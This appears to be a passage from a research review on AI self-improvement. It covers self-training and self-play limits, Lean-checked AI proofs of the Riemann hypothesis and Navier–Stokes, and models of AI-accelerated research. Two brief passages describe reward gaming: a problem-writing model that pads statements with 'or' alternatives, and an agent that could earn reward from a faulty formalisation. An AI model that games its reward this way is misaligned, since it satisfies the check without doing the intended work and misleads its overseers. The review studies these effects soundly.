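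Song and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families on two sets of mathematics problems, with 128 answers to each question. The smallest models usually had no gap, although they solved some of the problems. When the models judged answers by reasoning about them and giving a score, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining compute. The researchers conjecture that it grows in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so that each tenfold increase would let a model remove the same additional share of its errors. The slope differed between model families, and the trend didn't appear in the absolute gap.

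The gap also depended on the task. On factual questions it was below one point for every model, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise the right answer either. On small Sudoku puzzles, where checking is much easier than solving, most models still had no gap, but a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model raised its accuracy from 9 to 26 percent by filtering its own solutions. So a task that is easy to check in principle is useful for self-training only if the model has learned to check it.

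Song and colleagues then repeated the cycle of answering, judging and training with models from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. With more rounds, the models did better on a single attempt but solved fewer problems when given many attempts, possibly because they were discarding rare correct answers that they failed to recognise. Part of the first-round gain in the two smaller models came just from learning the expected answer format.

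These experiments used 2024 models, but later work supports the main trend. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) trained models on open-ended tasks by comparing pairs of answers. After training, a 0.6-billion-parameter model beat its original version in 54.6 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would mean no improvement. The figure rose with model size, reaching 75.2 percent at 14 billion parameters.

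Image models may have a particularly large gap between how well they judge and how well they draw, because they can often spot mistakes in a picture that they couldn't have drawn correctly. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) had one model write 5,000 descriptions, draw eight pictures of each, score them and train on the best. After 600 training steps, which took about seven hours on eight processors, the model had improved on six image-generation benchmarks. This was a single round of self-training, so it doesn't show how soon the gains from repeated rounds would level off.

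*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) describes the slowdown mathematically. In its model, the solver-verifier gap drives learning, so progress slows as the gap closes. Learning can stop before the gap reaches zero.

A system could delay this by improving its judgement. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a model that learned to judge solutions to programming problems before learning to write them reached an accuracy of about 0.38, while training without that first stage levelled off at about 0.33. Combining checks also helps. Song and colleagues found that requiring an answer to pass three different checks by the same model usually gave a larger gap than any single check. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combined checks from several imperfect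 verifiers, and its results kept improving as the number of candidate answers grew, while other methods levelled off after a few.

### Self-training as stored search

A language model may contain good answers that take a lot of computation to find. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) describe self-training as a way to build the results of that search into the model's parameters, so that the model can produce those answers easily. They call this "sharpening".

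In Huang, Block and colleagues' main example, the model judges an answer by the probability it gives to the whole text. This is easy to calculate for any one answer, but finding the most probable answer can require an enormous search. Picking the most probable token at each step doesn't reliably find it, because a likely first word can lead to an unlikely sentence. A simple approximation is to have the model write 50 answers and choose the most probable. They found that this often did better on reasoning tasks than picking the most probable token at each step. They then trained models on the selected answers, which kept much of the benefit without having to write 50 answers each time.

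The cost of sharpening depends on how often the original model produces its best answer, where "best" means the one it rates most highly. The relevant quantity is

C = average over questions of 1/(probability of the best answer)

which is the average number of attempts needed to produce that answer once. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to C. Rare answers dominate this average. If the best answer has a probability of one in ten on 90 percent of questions and one in 10,000 on the rest, C is about 1,009, and almost all of it comes from the difficult tenth. This is Schaul's coverage condition expressed as a cost in compute. The proof leaves a way around the limit, because a method that deliberately explores unusual answers can need far fewer samples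 if the problem has the right structure.

Sharpening stops changing a model once the model always gives the answer it originally rated highest. This fits the rapid saturation in Song and colleagues' experiments and the loss of variety under majority voting. Collapse is possible because the answer a model rates highest may be wrong. The theory describes systems that judge themselves, so it doesn't limit a system that writes new problems and has an exact checker.

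### Two hundred rounds of self-play

Most experiments in which models write their own problems were too short to show whether the models keep improving. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran one for 200 rounds in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, and the models generated more than 6 billion tokens. One model, the Solver, tried to solve as many of 3,323 mathematics problems as possible, and a proof checker judged every attempt. Another, the Conjecturer, wrote an easier, related problem for each one that remained unsolved. Both started as copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that already specialised in formal proofs.

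The Conjecturer's reward favoured difficult but solvable problems, much as in *Absolute Zero*. Over a long run with this reward alone, the Conjecturer increasingly wrote long, convoluted statements, and more than 80 percent of them ended in a list of alternatives joined by "or". The Solver could prove many of these, but doing so didn't help it solve the original problems. Bailey and colleagues therefore added a Guide, another copy of the starting model, which scored each new problem for relevance and clarity.

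They fitted the same kind of S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, and estimated the share of the original problems that each method would eventually solve:

| Method | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the original problems only | about 60% |
| Self-play without the Guide | 65.5% |
| Self-play with the Guide | 67.1% |

Self-play passed the estimated ceiling of ordinary reinforcement learning in fewer than 80 rounds and eventually solved almost a tenth of the problems that ordinary training never solved. By the end of the run, the small model had solved more problems than a related model with 671 billion parameters solved with four attempts at each problem. That comparison favours the small model because it had made many more attempts at every problem.

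This is the best evidence so far that language models can keep learning from their own problems for a long time. It's also evidence of a limit, because the fitted curve flattens with about a third of the problems unsolved. The proof checker didn't rely on majority vote, so wrong labels can't explain the plateau. Bailey and colleagues instead point to a loss of variety in one or both models. When they trained the Solver with a different algorithm, it soon solved each problem either every time or never. The Conjecturer then got no reward for any problem it wrote, and self-play did no better than training without it.

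Keeping the Conjecturer fixed avoided the convoluted problems, but the Solver soon mastered the kinds of problem that a fixed Conjecturer could write, and useful ones ran out. This approach still worked better than ordinary reinforcement learning, but worse than letting the Conjecturer learn, even without the Guide.

The Guide raised the estimated ceiling by only 1.6 points, and the estimates can vary by about 1.1. Asking for problems related to the unsolved ones seems to have mattered more. When the Conjecturer worked without the Guide and without seeing the unsolved problems, it wrote plenty of difficult problems, but self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

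The targets came from outside the system and were human-written mathematics problems translated into the proof checker's language. Bailey and colleagues also used GPT-5 mini to remove faulty translations and 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini to teach the Guide its answer format. They revised the Guide's instructions by hand after reviewing the problems it had let through.

Another way to keep self-made problems useful is to base them on existing text. *SPADE* (2026) reports that PasoDoble, a system whose problem-writer draws on pretraining text, kept improving past the point where R-Zero levelled off. This requires no new external data if the text is already part of the system's corpus, but the variety of the problems depends on the variety of that corpus.

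Bailey and colleagues expect that a fixed Guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, because the kind of practice that helps will change as the Solver improves. They suggest training the Guide to favour problems that soon lead to a solution of the target problem. This resembles Schaul's "meta-critic", which would judge a game by what the agent gains from playing it. It also has the same weakness, because the Guide has nothing to learn from until a practice problem has led to a solution.

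## Proving theorems with a proof checker

Schaul illustrates a closed system with a theorem-proving program much like Bailey and colleagues' self-play prover, but one that runs until it proves the Riemann hypothesis, which in 2024 was the most famous open problem in mathematics. In November 2026 a mathematician working with a language model proved the hypothesis, and proof checkers confirmed the result, but the process was far from a closed system.

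### Schaul's illustration

In Schaul's example, the system contains

- an agent that reads and writes mathematical statements and proofs
- a proof checker, such as Lean
- a collection C of theorems and conjectures
- a collection L of lemmas (smaller results that help to prove larger ones), which starts empty
- a reward of +1 for each new, verified proof of a statement in C.

An outside observer cares only whether the agent has proved the Riemann hypothesis. Inside the system, the agent breaks hard statements into lemmas and adds them to L. With practice, it writes lemmas that it can reuse more widely, and it can prove a growing share of C, eventually including the Riemann hypothesis.

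The agent is rewarded only for proving statements in C, so a lemma is useful only if it helps prove one of them. The Riemann hypothesis gives no feedback until the agent proves it, so until then the agent has to learn everything from easier statements. At every stage, C therefore needs to include some statements that are just within the agent's reach and that require the right techniques. This is another form of the coverage condition, and the example doesn't explain how to fill C.

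Schaul also notes that mathematics isn't fully representative, because a proof checker removes most of the difficulty of getting feedback. Even complete success in mathematics would provide little evidence about systems that have to judge essays or business plans.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one defines an even number as 2n for some whole number n. For even numbers 2j and 2k, one then gives j + k as the whole number for their sum and shows that 2j + 2k = 2(j + k).

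Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a statement that passes this check follows from Lean's axioms, no matter how the proof was found. An AI system can therefore submit millions of careless arguments, and none will pass just because it sounds convincing, whereas a learned critic might accept one for that reason.

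The kernel can't detect when a formal statement differs from what its author intended. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If the person who writes it in Lean accidentally allows zero, the statement becomes false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. An agent rewarded for proving or disproving the statement could then earn its reward with a valid one-line disproof that shows nothing about the real theorem. Bailey and colleagues had to remove faulty translations from their problem set.

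A file can also compile without proving anything. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step, or declare a new axiom. Checking a proof from an unfamiliar source therefore involves several separate questions. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, applied four criteria to the new proof:

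- The formal statement is the right one. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- The code compiles without errors, which dozens of people confirmed.
- The code proves that exact statement. Two independent tools compared the final theorem with Mathlib's version.
- The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

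Two of the checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The checkers also worked from an inert export of the original files, so malicious code hidden in those files could not have interfered with the checking.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo reports a separate check in which all 175,187 files compiled and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independent kernel also checked the 1,484,729 declarations behind those theorems and found no errors. A proof checker can therefore give exact feedback even on a proof that no person could read in full.

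Lean checks only whether a proof is valid. It accepts long, tangled proofs as well as short, readable ones, so a system that is also meant to produce understanding needs another source of feedback.

### Training on Lean's verdicts

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that Schaul lists among the successes of reinforcement learning, is one of the closest real counterparts to the illustration. It trains on problems translated from ordinary mathematical writing, learning from whether Lean accepts its proofs. When a problem is very hard, AlphaProof also generates variants of it and trains on those while still working on the original. This is one way to fill C, since the system generates the intermediate problems that its collection lacks.

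In 2025, Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma introduced a self-play theorem prover that also has a conjecturer that writes new statements and a prover that tries to prove them. Bailey and colleagues' system is similar, and its plateau suggests that exact feedback may not be enough for a prover to reach a distant goal.

Schaul also notes that AlphaZero reached mastery from scratch, while language models start with broad competence but may be less efficient at learning beyond it. Both 2026 results below came from language models.

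### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on one particular line. If it is true, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, the company's language model. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. The code also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which govern how primes are distributed in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

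The argument comes from a method of Stepanov's that uses repeated zeros. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats. If one can build such a polynomial with a tenfold zero at every solution of some equation, then the equation has at most 100 solutions. Stepanov used this kind of bound to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems.

Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. According to passages of Alpöge's note quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the solution was to imitate one with a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. For a sum over primes of length X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, or about 1,000 for a sum of length one million.

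According to the note, Alpöge was already trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and found the right full-scale counterpart to that setting. Claude then took over much of the work. Alpöge describes the chain as one of tens of striking contributions. Maier reports that Alpöge has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

The note's timeline covers 41 days, from 6 October to 16 November. This understates the work behind the proof, because the timeline begins with an OpenAI announcement. That day, OpenAI also published an AI-generated proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes that proof as an unexpected combination of known ideas, built partly on techniques from human number theorists.

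The amount of compute used is unknown. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge had not disclosed it when the proof came out.

The proof's length is a poor guide to how much work it took. Alpöge's note put a prose version at more than 250,000 pages. Landymore reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge later called this figure a joke, gave the real length as 60,000 pages and guessed that most of the material was unnecessary. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. Rubinstein found that it also passed all the checks.

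### How closed the system was

The table sets the Riemann project beside Schaul's example.

| | Schaul's illustration | The 2026 proof |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | A proof checker such as Lean | Lean, then several independent checkers |
| Knowledge at the start | A collection of statements, and no lemmas | A language model trained on human mathematics, and the Mathlib library |
| Lemmas | The agent writes and stores its own | About 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the released code |
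| New outside results | None | OpenAI's results of 6 October |
| Direction | None after the start | A number theorist chose the approach |
| Training during the work | The agent learns from each verified proof | Not disclosed |
| Compute | Unspecified | Not disclosed |

Human mathematics was probably the most important outside contribution. The proof draws on many areas of number theory that people developed over more than a century. A closed system without this work could in principle still have found the proof by brute force.

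In practice, the search would be hopeless. If each line of the 76,000-line version required only one choice between two options, there would be 2^76,000 possible proofs, or about 10^22,900. Human mathematics eliminated most of that search by making useful definitions and arguments far more probable than random ones. In Achille and Soatto's terms, this was an enormous gain in speed.

It is also unclear how far the project counts as self-improvement. No public account shows that Anthropic trained Claude on its own proofs during those weeks. But Schaul's definition includes an agent's knowledge, as well as its parameters, among its "learned" parts. A model that proves a lemma, stores it and later builds on it improves in that sense even if its parameters never change.

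People disagree about how much Alpöge's guidance mattered. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that the proof needed extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician and that current AI could not have found it alone.

An earlier attempt gives this view some support. In August 2026, Claude tried to prove the hypothesis with much less help. According to Anthropic, it failed but produced a new partial result about the share of zeros that provably lie on the line. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 other copies of itself vet its approaches, while its human supervisors offered little more than encouragement. The mathematician James Maynard saw no way to extend any of these approaches to the full hypothesis.

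But other things besides the guidance changed between August and November. OpenAI's October results were available by then, and Anthropic may have used a better model or far more compute. The two attempts therefore can't show how much of the difference was due to Alpöge, or whether Claude would have succeeded on its own with more time.

### The price of the Navier–Stokes proof

More is public about an earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know since the 1930s whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This resolved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which also include the Riemann hypothesis. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each problem.

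OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company set an unreleased model to work on all the open Millennium problems and several others. The model ran as many agents at once, organized into groups. Agents could message others in their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that breakdown is impossible, and others tried to construct an example of it.

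Nearly 100 of the agents first solved an easier problem, showing in about 50 hours that a fluid without viscosity can break down even with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this proof to build on. The winning group had around 10,000 agents running at once and found its proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

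| | Navier–Stokes | All problems attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | 2.7 million | 4.9 million |
| Tokens written | about 130 billion | about 300 billion |

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives said solving the problem cost "millions of dollars". Willison (2026), in a post also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, estimates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At the same rate, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. Both figures are based on the retail price of a different model and cover only the text that the agents wrote.

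The number of operations was modest by the standards of training. If the model used a trillion parameters for each token, which is only a guess, writing 130 billion tokens took about

2 × 10¹² × 1.3 × 10¹¹ = 2.6 × 10²³ FLOPs

or less than half the compute used to train Chinchilla in 2022. The agents also had to read their prompts and one another's messages, which adds to this. None of these figures includes the cost of training the model, without which the search would presumably have failed at any price.

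This system was more autonomous than the Riemann project but still not closed. OpenAI's researchers chose the problems, moved agents between them and used the company's coding tool, Codex, to pass the most useful ideas between groups. Dan Roberts, one of the researchers, compared the team to a bumblebee (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’*, 2026). The researchers also replaced the model during the run with a version that had trained for longer. OpenAI doesn't say whether that training included any of the agents' own proofs.

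Even the decision to start relied on outside information, because OpenAI launched the effort after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. The rumours turned out to relate to work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. The two had spent almost a year on related questions, using Claude and Codex, before a breakthrough in August. OpenAI says it did not see their work before publication, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

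Buckmaster and Alpöge later found a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. They announced it on the same day as the Riemann proof, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

### The data that a scaling law would need

These proofs don't establish a scaling law. Fitting one requires success rates at several levels of compute, and the Riemann hypothesis proof is a single success at an unknown level. Even if the compute budget were known, one success in one attempt would be statistically compatible with any success rate from about 5 to 100 percent. Companies also choose which results to announce, so published successes are not a fair sample of attempts.

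A curve through OpenAI's two figures would not isolate the effect of compute. The easier fluid problem took at most 5,000 agent-hours (100 agents for 50 hours), while Navier–Stokes took up to 880,000, or about 176 times as many. The problems were also different, the model improved along the way, and the agents working on Navier–Stokes had the easier proof to start from.

Forecasts made before the Riemann proof suggest that no one had a reliable scaling law to base them on. Williams reports that expert forecasters gave a 10 percent chance that anyone, human or AI, would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. The leading mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

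To measure how proving ability grows with compute, researchers could choose perhaps 100 open problems in advance and have experts check the Lean statements. They would run the same model on all of them with, say, one billion, ten billion and 100 billion tokens per problem, and publish every failure. If the true success rate were 20 percent, the standard error would be four percentage points, so the test could detect a large effect of compute. But at Willison's price, the largest budget alone would cost $5 million per problem, or $500 million in all. Researchers would probably have to use easier problems or cheaper models and extrapolate, as Jones did with small Hex boards.

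That experiment would measure search by a fixed model. To measure self-improvement, researchers would have to run a second version that trains on its own verified proofs, and give both versions the same total compute, including any used for training. They would also have to withhold new papers and human advice from both versions, or record every intervention. If the version that trains on its own proofs pulled ahead and kept its lead as compute grew, that would be direct evidence for Schaul's claim. If the two curves met, it would suggest that the system was only using more compute to find proofs that the original model could already reach.

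## AI systems improving the methods that train them

A model learns only as much from a fixed corpus as its training method can extract, and people keep finding better methods. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, strong weight decay and ensembles made 200 million tokens as useful as about five times as many would otherwise have been. An AI system that could find such methods itself might keep improving with the same data and computers. Each improved model might also be better at research, so progress could speed up where other closed systems level off.

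### How fast methods improve

Researchers usually judge a training method by the compute it needs to reach a given level of capability. If last year's method needs 10²⁵ FLOPs and this year's needs 10²⁴, efficiency has risen tenfold. Epoch AI calls such gains "software progress" because they can come from better data as well as better algorithms.

Most estimates are high and very uncertain. The statistical studies that Epoch AI collected mostly cover pretraining, and their central estimates run from 3 to 20 times a year, with error ranges from 1.1 to 300. The essay's own best guess, including post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Few developers publish their training compute, so the studies have little data. Some also assume that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. This is false, and the true growth rate could be several times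 lower or higher than they estimate as a result.

Anthropic's disclosures also suggest fast progress. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, including some that were the most capable at the time. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any single run. Compute still matters because Anthropic also uses a great deal of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

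### The research growth model

The standard model of this process comes from the economics of research. Efficiency, A, grows because of research input, S:

growth rate of A = θ · S^λ · A^(−β)

The constant θ sets the overall pace. λ measures how much extra research helps. If λ = 1, doubling the research doubles the growth rate. If λ is smaller, the growth rate less than doubles because some of the extra researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If β = 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same amount of research produces.

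While people do the research, S grows only as fast as developers hire staff and buy computers. If AI does the research, S depends on A, because a more efficient model lets the same hardware run more AI researchers, or better ones. In the simplest case S is proportional to A. Measuring both in the same units gives

growth rate of A = θ · A^(λ−β)

If the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster, even without additional computers. If r is less than 1, efficiency still rises, but more and more slowly.

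The table shows what this means if λ = 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. The values of β are invented.

| β | r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 17 months | 24 months | 75 years |

With r = 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than three and a half years. This is impossible, so the formula must fail at some point. Training runs take time, and efficiency presumably has a limit, though nobody knows what it is. *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast from the research organisation Forethought, discusses an estimate based on the Chinchilla law for an ideal brain the size of a honeybee's that learns for a million years. Forethought researcher James Tillman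 doubts that the law can support such an estimate.

### Estimating r

When S grows steadily from outside, A can grow steadily only if S^λ and A^β rise at the same rate. It follows that

r = growth rate of A / growth rate of S

so past data can in principle provide an estimate. The growth rates here are logarithmic. If research input and efficiency both triple every year, r is 1. If research input triples and efficiency grows tenfold, r is ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1.

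Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, according to Epoch AI. Many of them assume that efficiency triples each year. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider this too slow. Using Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold yearly gain instead would roughly double r by the formula above and put many of the estimates above 1.

The calculation also assumes, for convenience, that S is proportional to A. A method that reduces the compute needed for training doesn't necessarily reduce the compute needed to run the trained model, which determines how many AI researchers fit on the hardware. On the other hand, a more capable model might be far more useful than an extra copy of the old one.

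### Experiments that need compute

New training methods need testing, and many that work on small models fail on large ones. With the same computers, a million AI researchers could propose more experiments than a thousand researchers could, but they couldn't run more experiments of the same size.

To include this in the model, let research input combine labour, L, and the compute available for experiments, K:

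S = L^a · K^(1−a)

If compute K is fixed and labour L is proportional to A, growth accelerates only if aλ is greater than β, so r must exceed 1/a. If labour and compute matter equally, a is 1/2 and the threshold rises from 1 to 2. This version is still fairly optimistic because it assumes that enough labour can always make up for missing compute. If each experiment instead needs some minimum amount of compute that labour can't replace, S stops rising and growth slows as ideas get harder to find.

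METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026 and found that the company's progress had sped up roughly twofold. METR guesses that AI was the main cause. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that growth in training compute had not also sped up. This is some evidence against the most extreme view, that extra research labour barely helps without faster growth in compute. It doesn't rule out the milder view that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the following 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

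However, AI assistance may not have caused the speed-up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by the blogger nostalgebraist, compares the developers' scores on Epoch AI's capability index. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and when coding agents were too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, so Anthropic may have got its gains from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. If so, the speed-up is not much evidence of how useful AI is as a researcher.

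### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Some methods help more as training runs get bigger. The best example is the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced the older LSTM. Epoch AI describes experiments from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOPs and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

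Developers enormously increased their compute while they were improving their methods. If the transformer's advantage grew with every larger training run, then some of the progress that looks like a steady flow of discoveries came from using one discovery at larger scales. A system with fixed compute wouldn't get those gains.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the study's overall figures. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold when measured along the actual growth in compute, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Using the slower rate would cut estimates of r roughly in half. Even the halved estimates may be too high, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from replacing the LSTM.

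The study also found that a group of small improvements that should together have made the transformer 3.5 times as efficient made it only 1.3 times as efficient. The 21,400 figure could be far off, because the study extrapolated to 10²³ FLOPs from experiments that used at most about 10¹⁸.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the argument but thinks the correction is small. Its size depends on how often developers measure their progress. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOPs in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOPs to match the second model, so efficiency appears to have risen 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company could train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOPs. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs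 to match that model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold.

In this example, the correction lowers r by about a quarter, compared with a half in the eight-year study. The correction is smaller because a company that compares each model with the last has only a year's growth in compute to correct for. Davidson is guessing that companies arrive at figures such as tenfold a year this way, and the size of the correction is based on invented numbers. Companies could settle the matter by publishing the second measurement.

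Epoch AI's essay argues that existing models of the feedback loop ignore training scale as a source of progress and therefore exaggerate what research alone can do. Its author now considers an explosive speed-up less likely, but still puts the chance of 100,000-fold software progress within a year of automation at about 15 percent. Better data may avoid the limit set by training scale, since its benefits may not depend on scale in the same way.

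Scale dependence could also make rapid progress more likely. Forethought compares it to a series of pools of undiscovered methods, each opening at a certain level of compute. A system that starts with much more compute than past researchers had might find an unexplored pool, and past rates of progress would then be a poor guide to future ones. This could only happen if someone first supplied the larger computers.

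### The loss records

If AI is already speeding up research on training, pretraining loss might be falling faster. OpenAI's November 2026 record and Anthropic's December record allow a partial check. In the table of selected values, the OpenAI figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the rest come from 机器之心.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Anthropic model | Loss |
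|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 0.99 | Claude 1 (March 2023) | 0.313 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.91 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 0.279 |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 0.876 | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 0.250 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 0.761 | Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 0.243 |
| Unreleased model (November 2026) | 0.732 | Unreleased model (November 2026) | 0.225 |

The two companies used different test text, so it makes no sense to compare one company's losses with the other's.

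For METR, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's record, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Techkoll reports that other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times.

OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from GPT-6.2 Astra, reaching 0.70 would take about five months at the new rate, but almost three years at the old one. Under the Chinchilla law, loss should instead fall more slowly over time if compute grows by the same factor every year, because each year removes a similar share of the reducible loss that remains.

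Anthropic's record shows a weaker version of the same pattern. Loss fell by about 0.02 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by about 0.04 a year from Mythos Preview to the unreleased model of November. But that comparison mixes release dates with the dates of internal models, which a company has before it releases them. Between Mythos Preview and Opus 5.5, which both have announcement dates, loss fell by only 0.007 in five months, no faster than before. METR also found Anthropic's acceleration less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had been falling steadily before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

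### Why OpenAI's curve bent

OpenAI's long flat stretch suggests an explanation that doesn't involve AI systems doing research. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then the company had far more compute than its last large pretraining run had used. Solving its pretraining problems would have let it apply the accumulated research and the spare compute over the next few months. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but considers it the default unless someone offers a better one.

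Delayed work could explain the fall in loss, and this explanation fits the dates well. But a backlog of research and unused compute can only be used up once, so the explanation will become less convincing if loss keeps falling at 0.156 a year through 2027.

Changes in the training data could have a similar effect. OpenAI measured loss on its own computer code. Recent models probably train on more code than older ones did, which could lower their loss just because their training text is more like the test. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions the amount of code in the training mix as one ordinary source of gains. The effect may be small, though. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that publicly available models' losses on code, web pages and other text were strongly correlated.

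The bend could also be partly an artefact of measurement. Toby Ord has raised this possibility, and Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits using only a small amount of test text. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and losses that aren't corrected for this would hide some of the progress made in 2024. This would make the early part of the curve look too flat, but it couldn't create the steep fall in 2026.

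AI systems are plausibly already helping to improve training methods. By 2026, coding agents were doing much more of the work of writing and testing training code, and METR's assessment of Anthropic is consistent with this. But in its post, OpenAI places the big effect in the future, suggesting that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

These causes can combine, and a chart of loss against date can't separate them. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. If loss fell along the old scaling curve, larger runs explain it, but if the curve moved down, better methods or data do. Capability indices don't help much either, since Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's nor METR's shows a bend at the same time.

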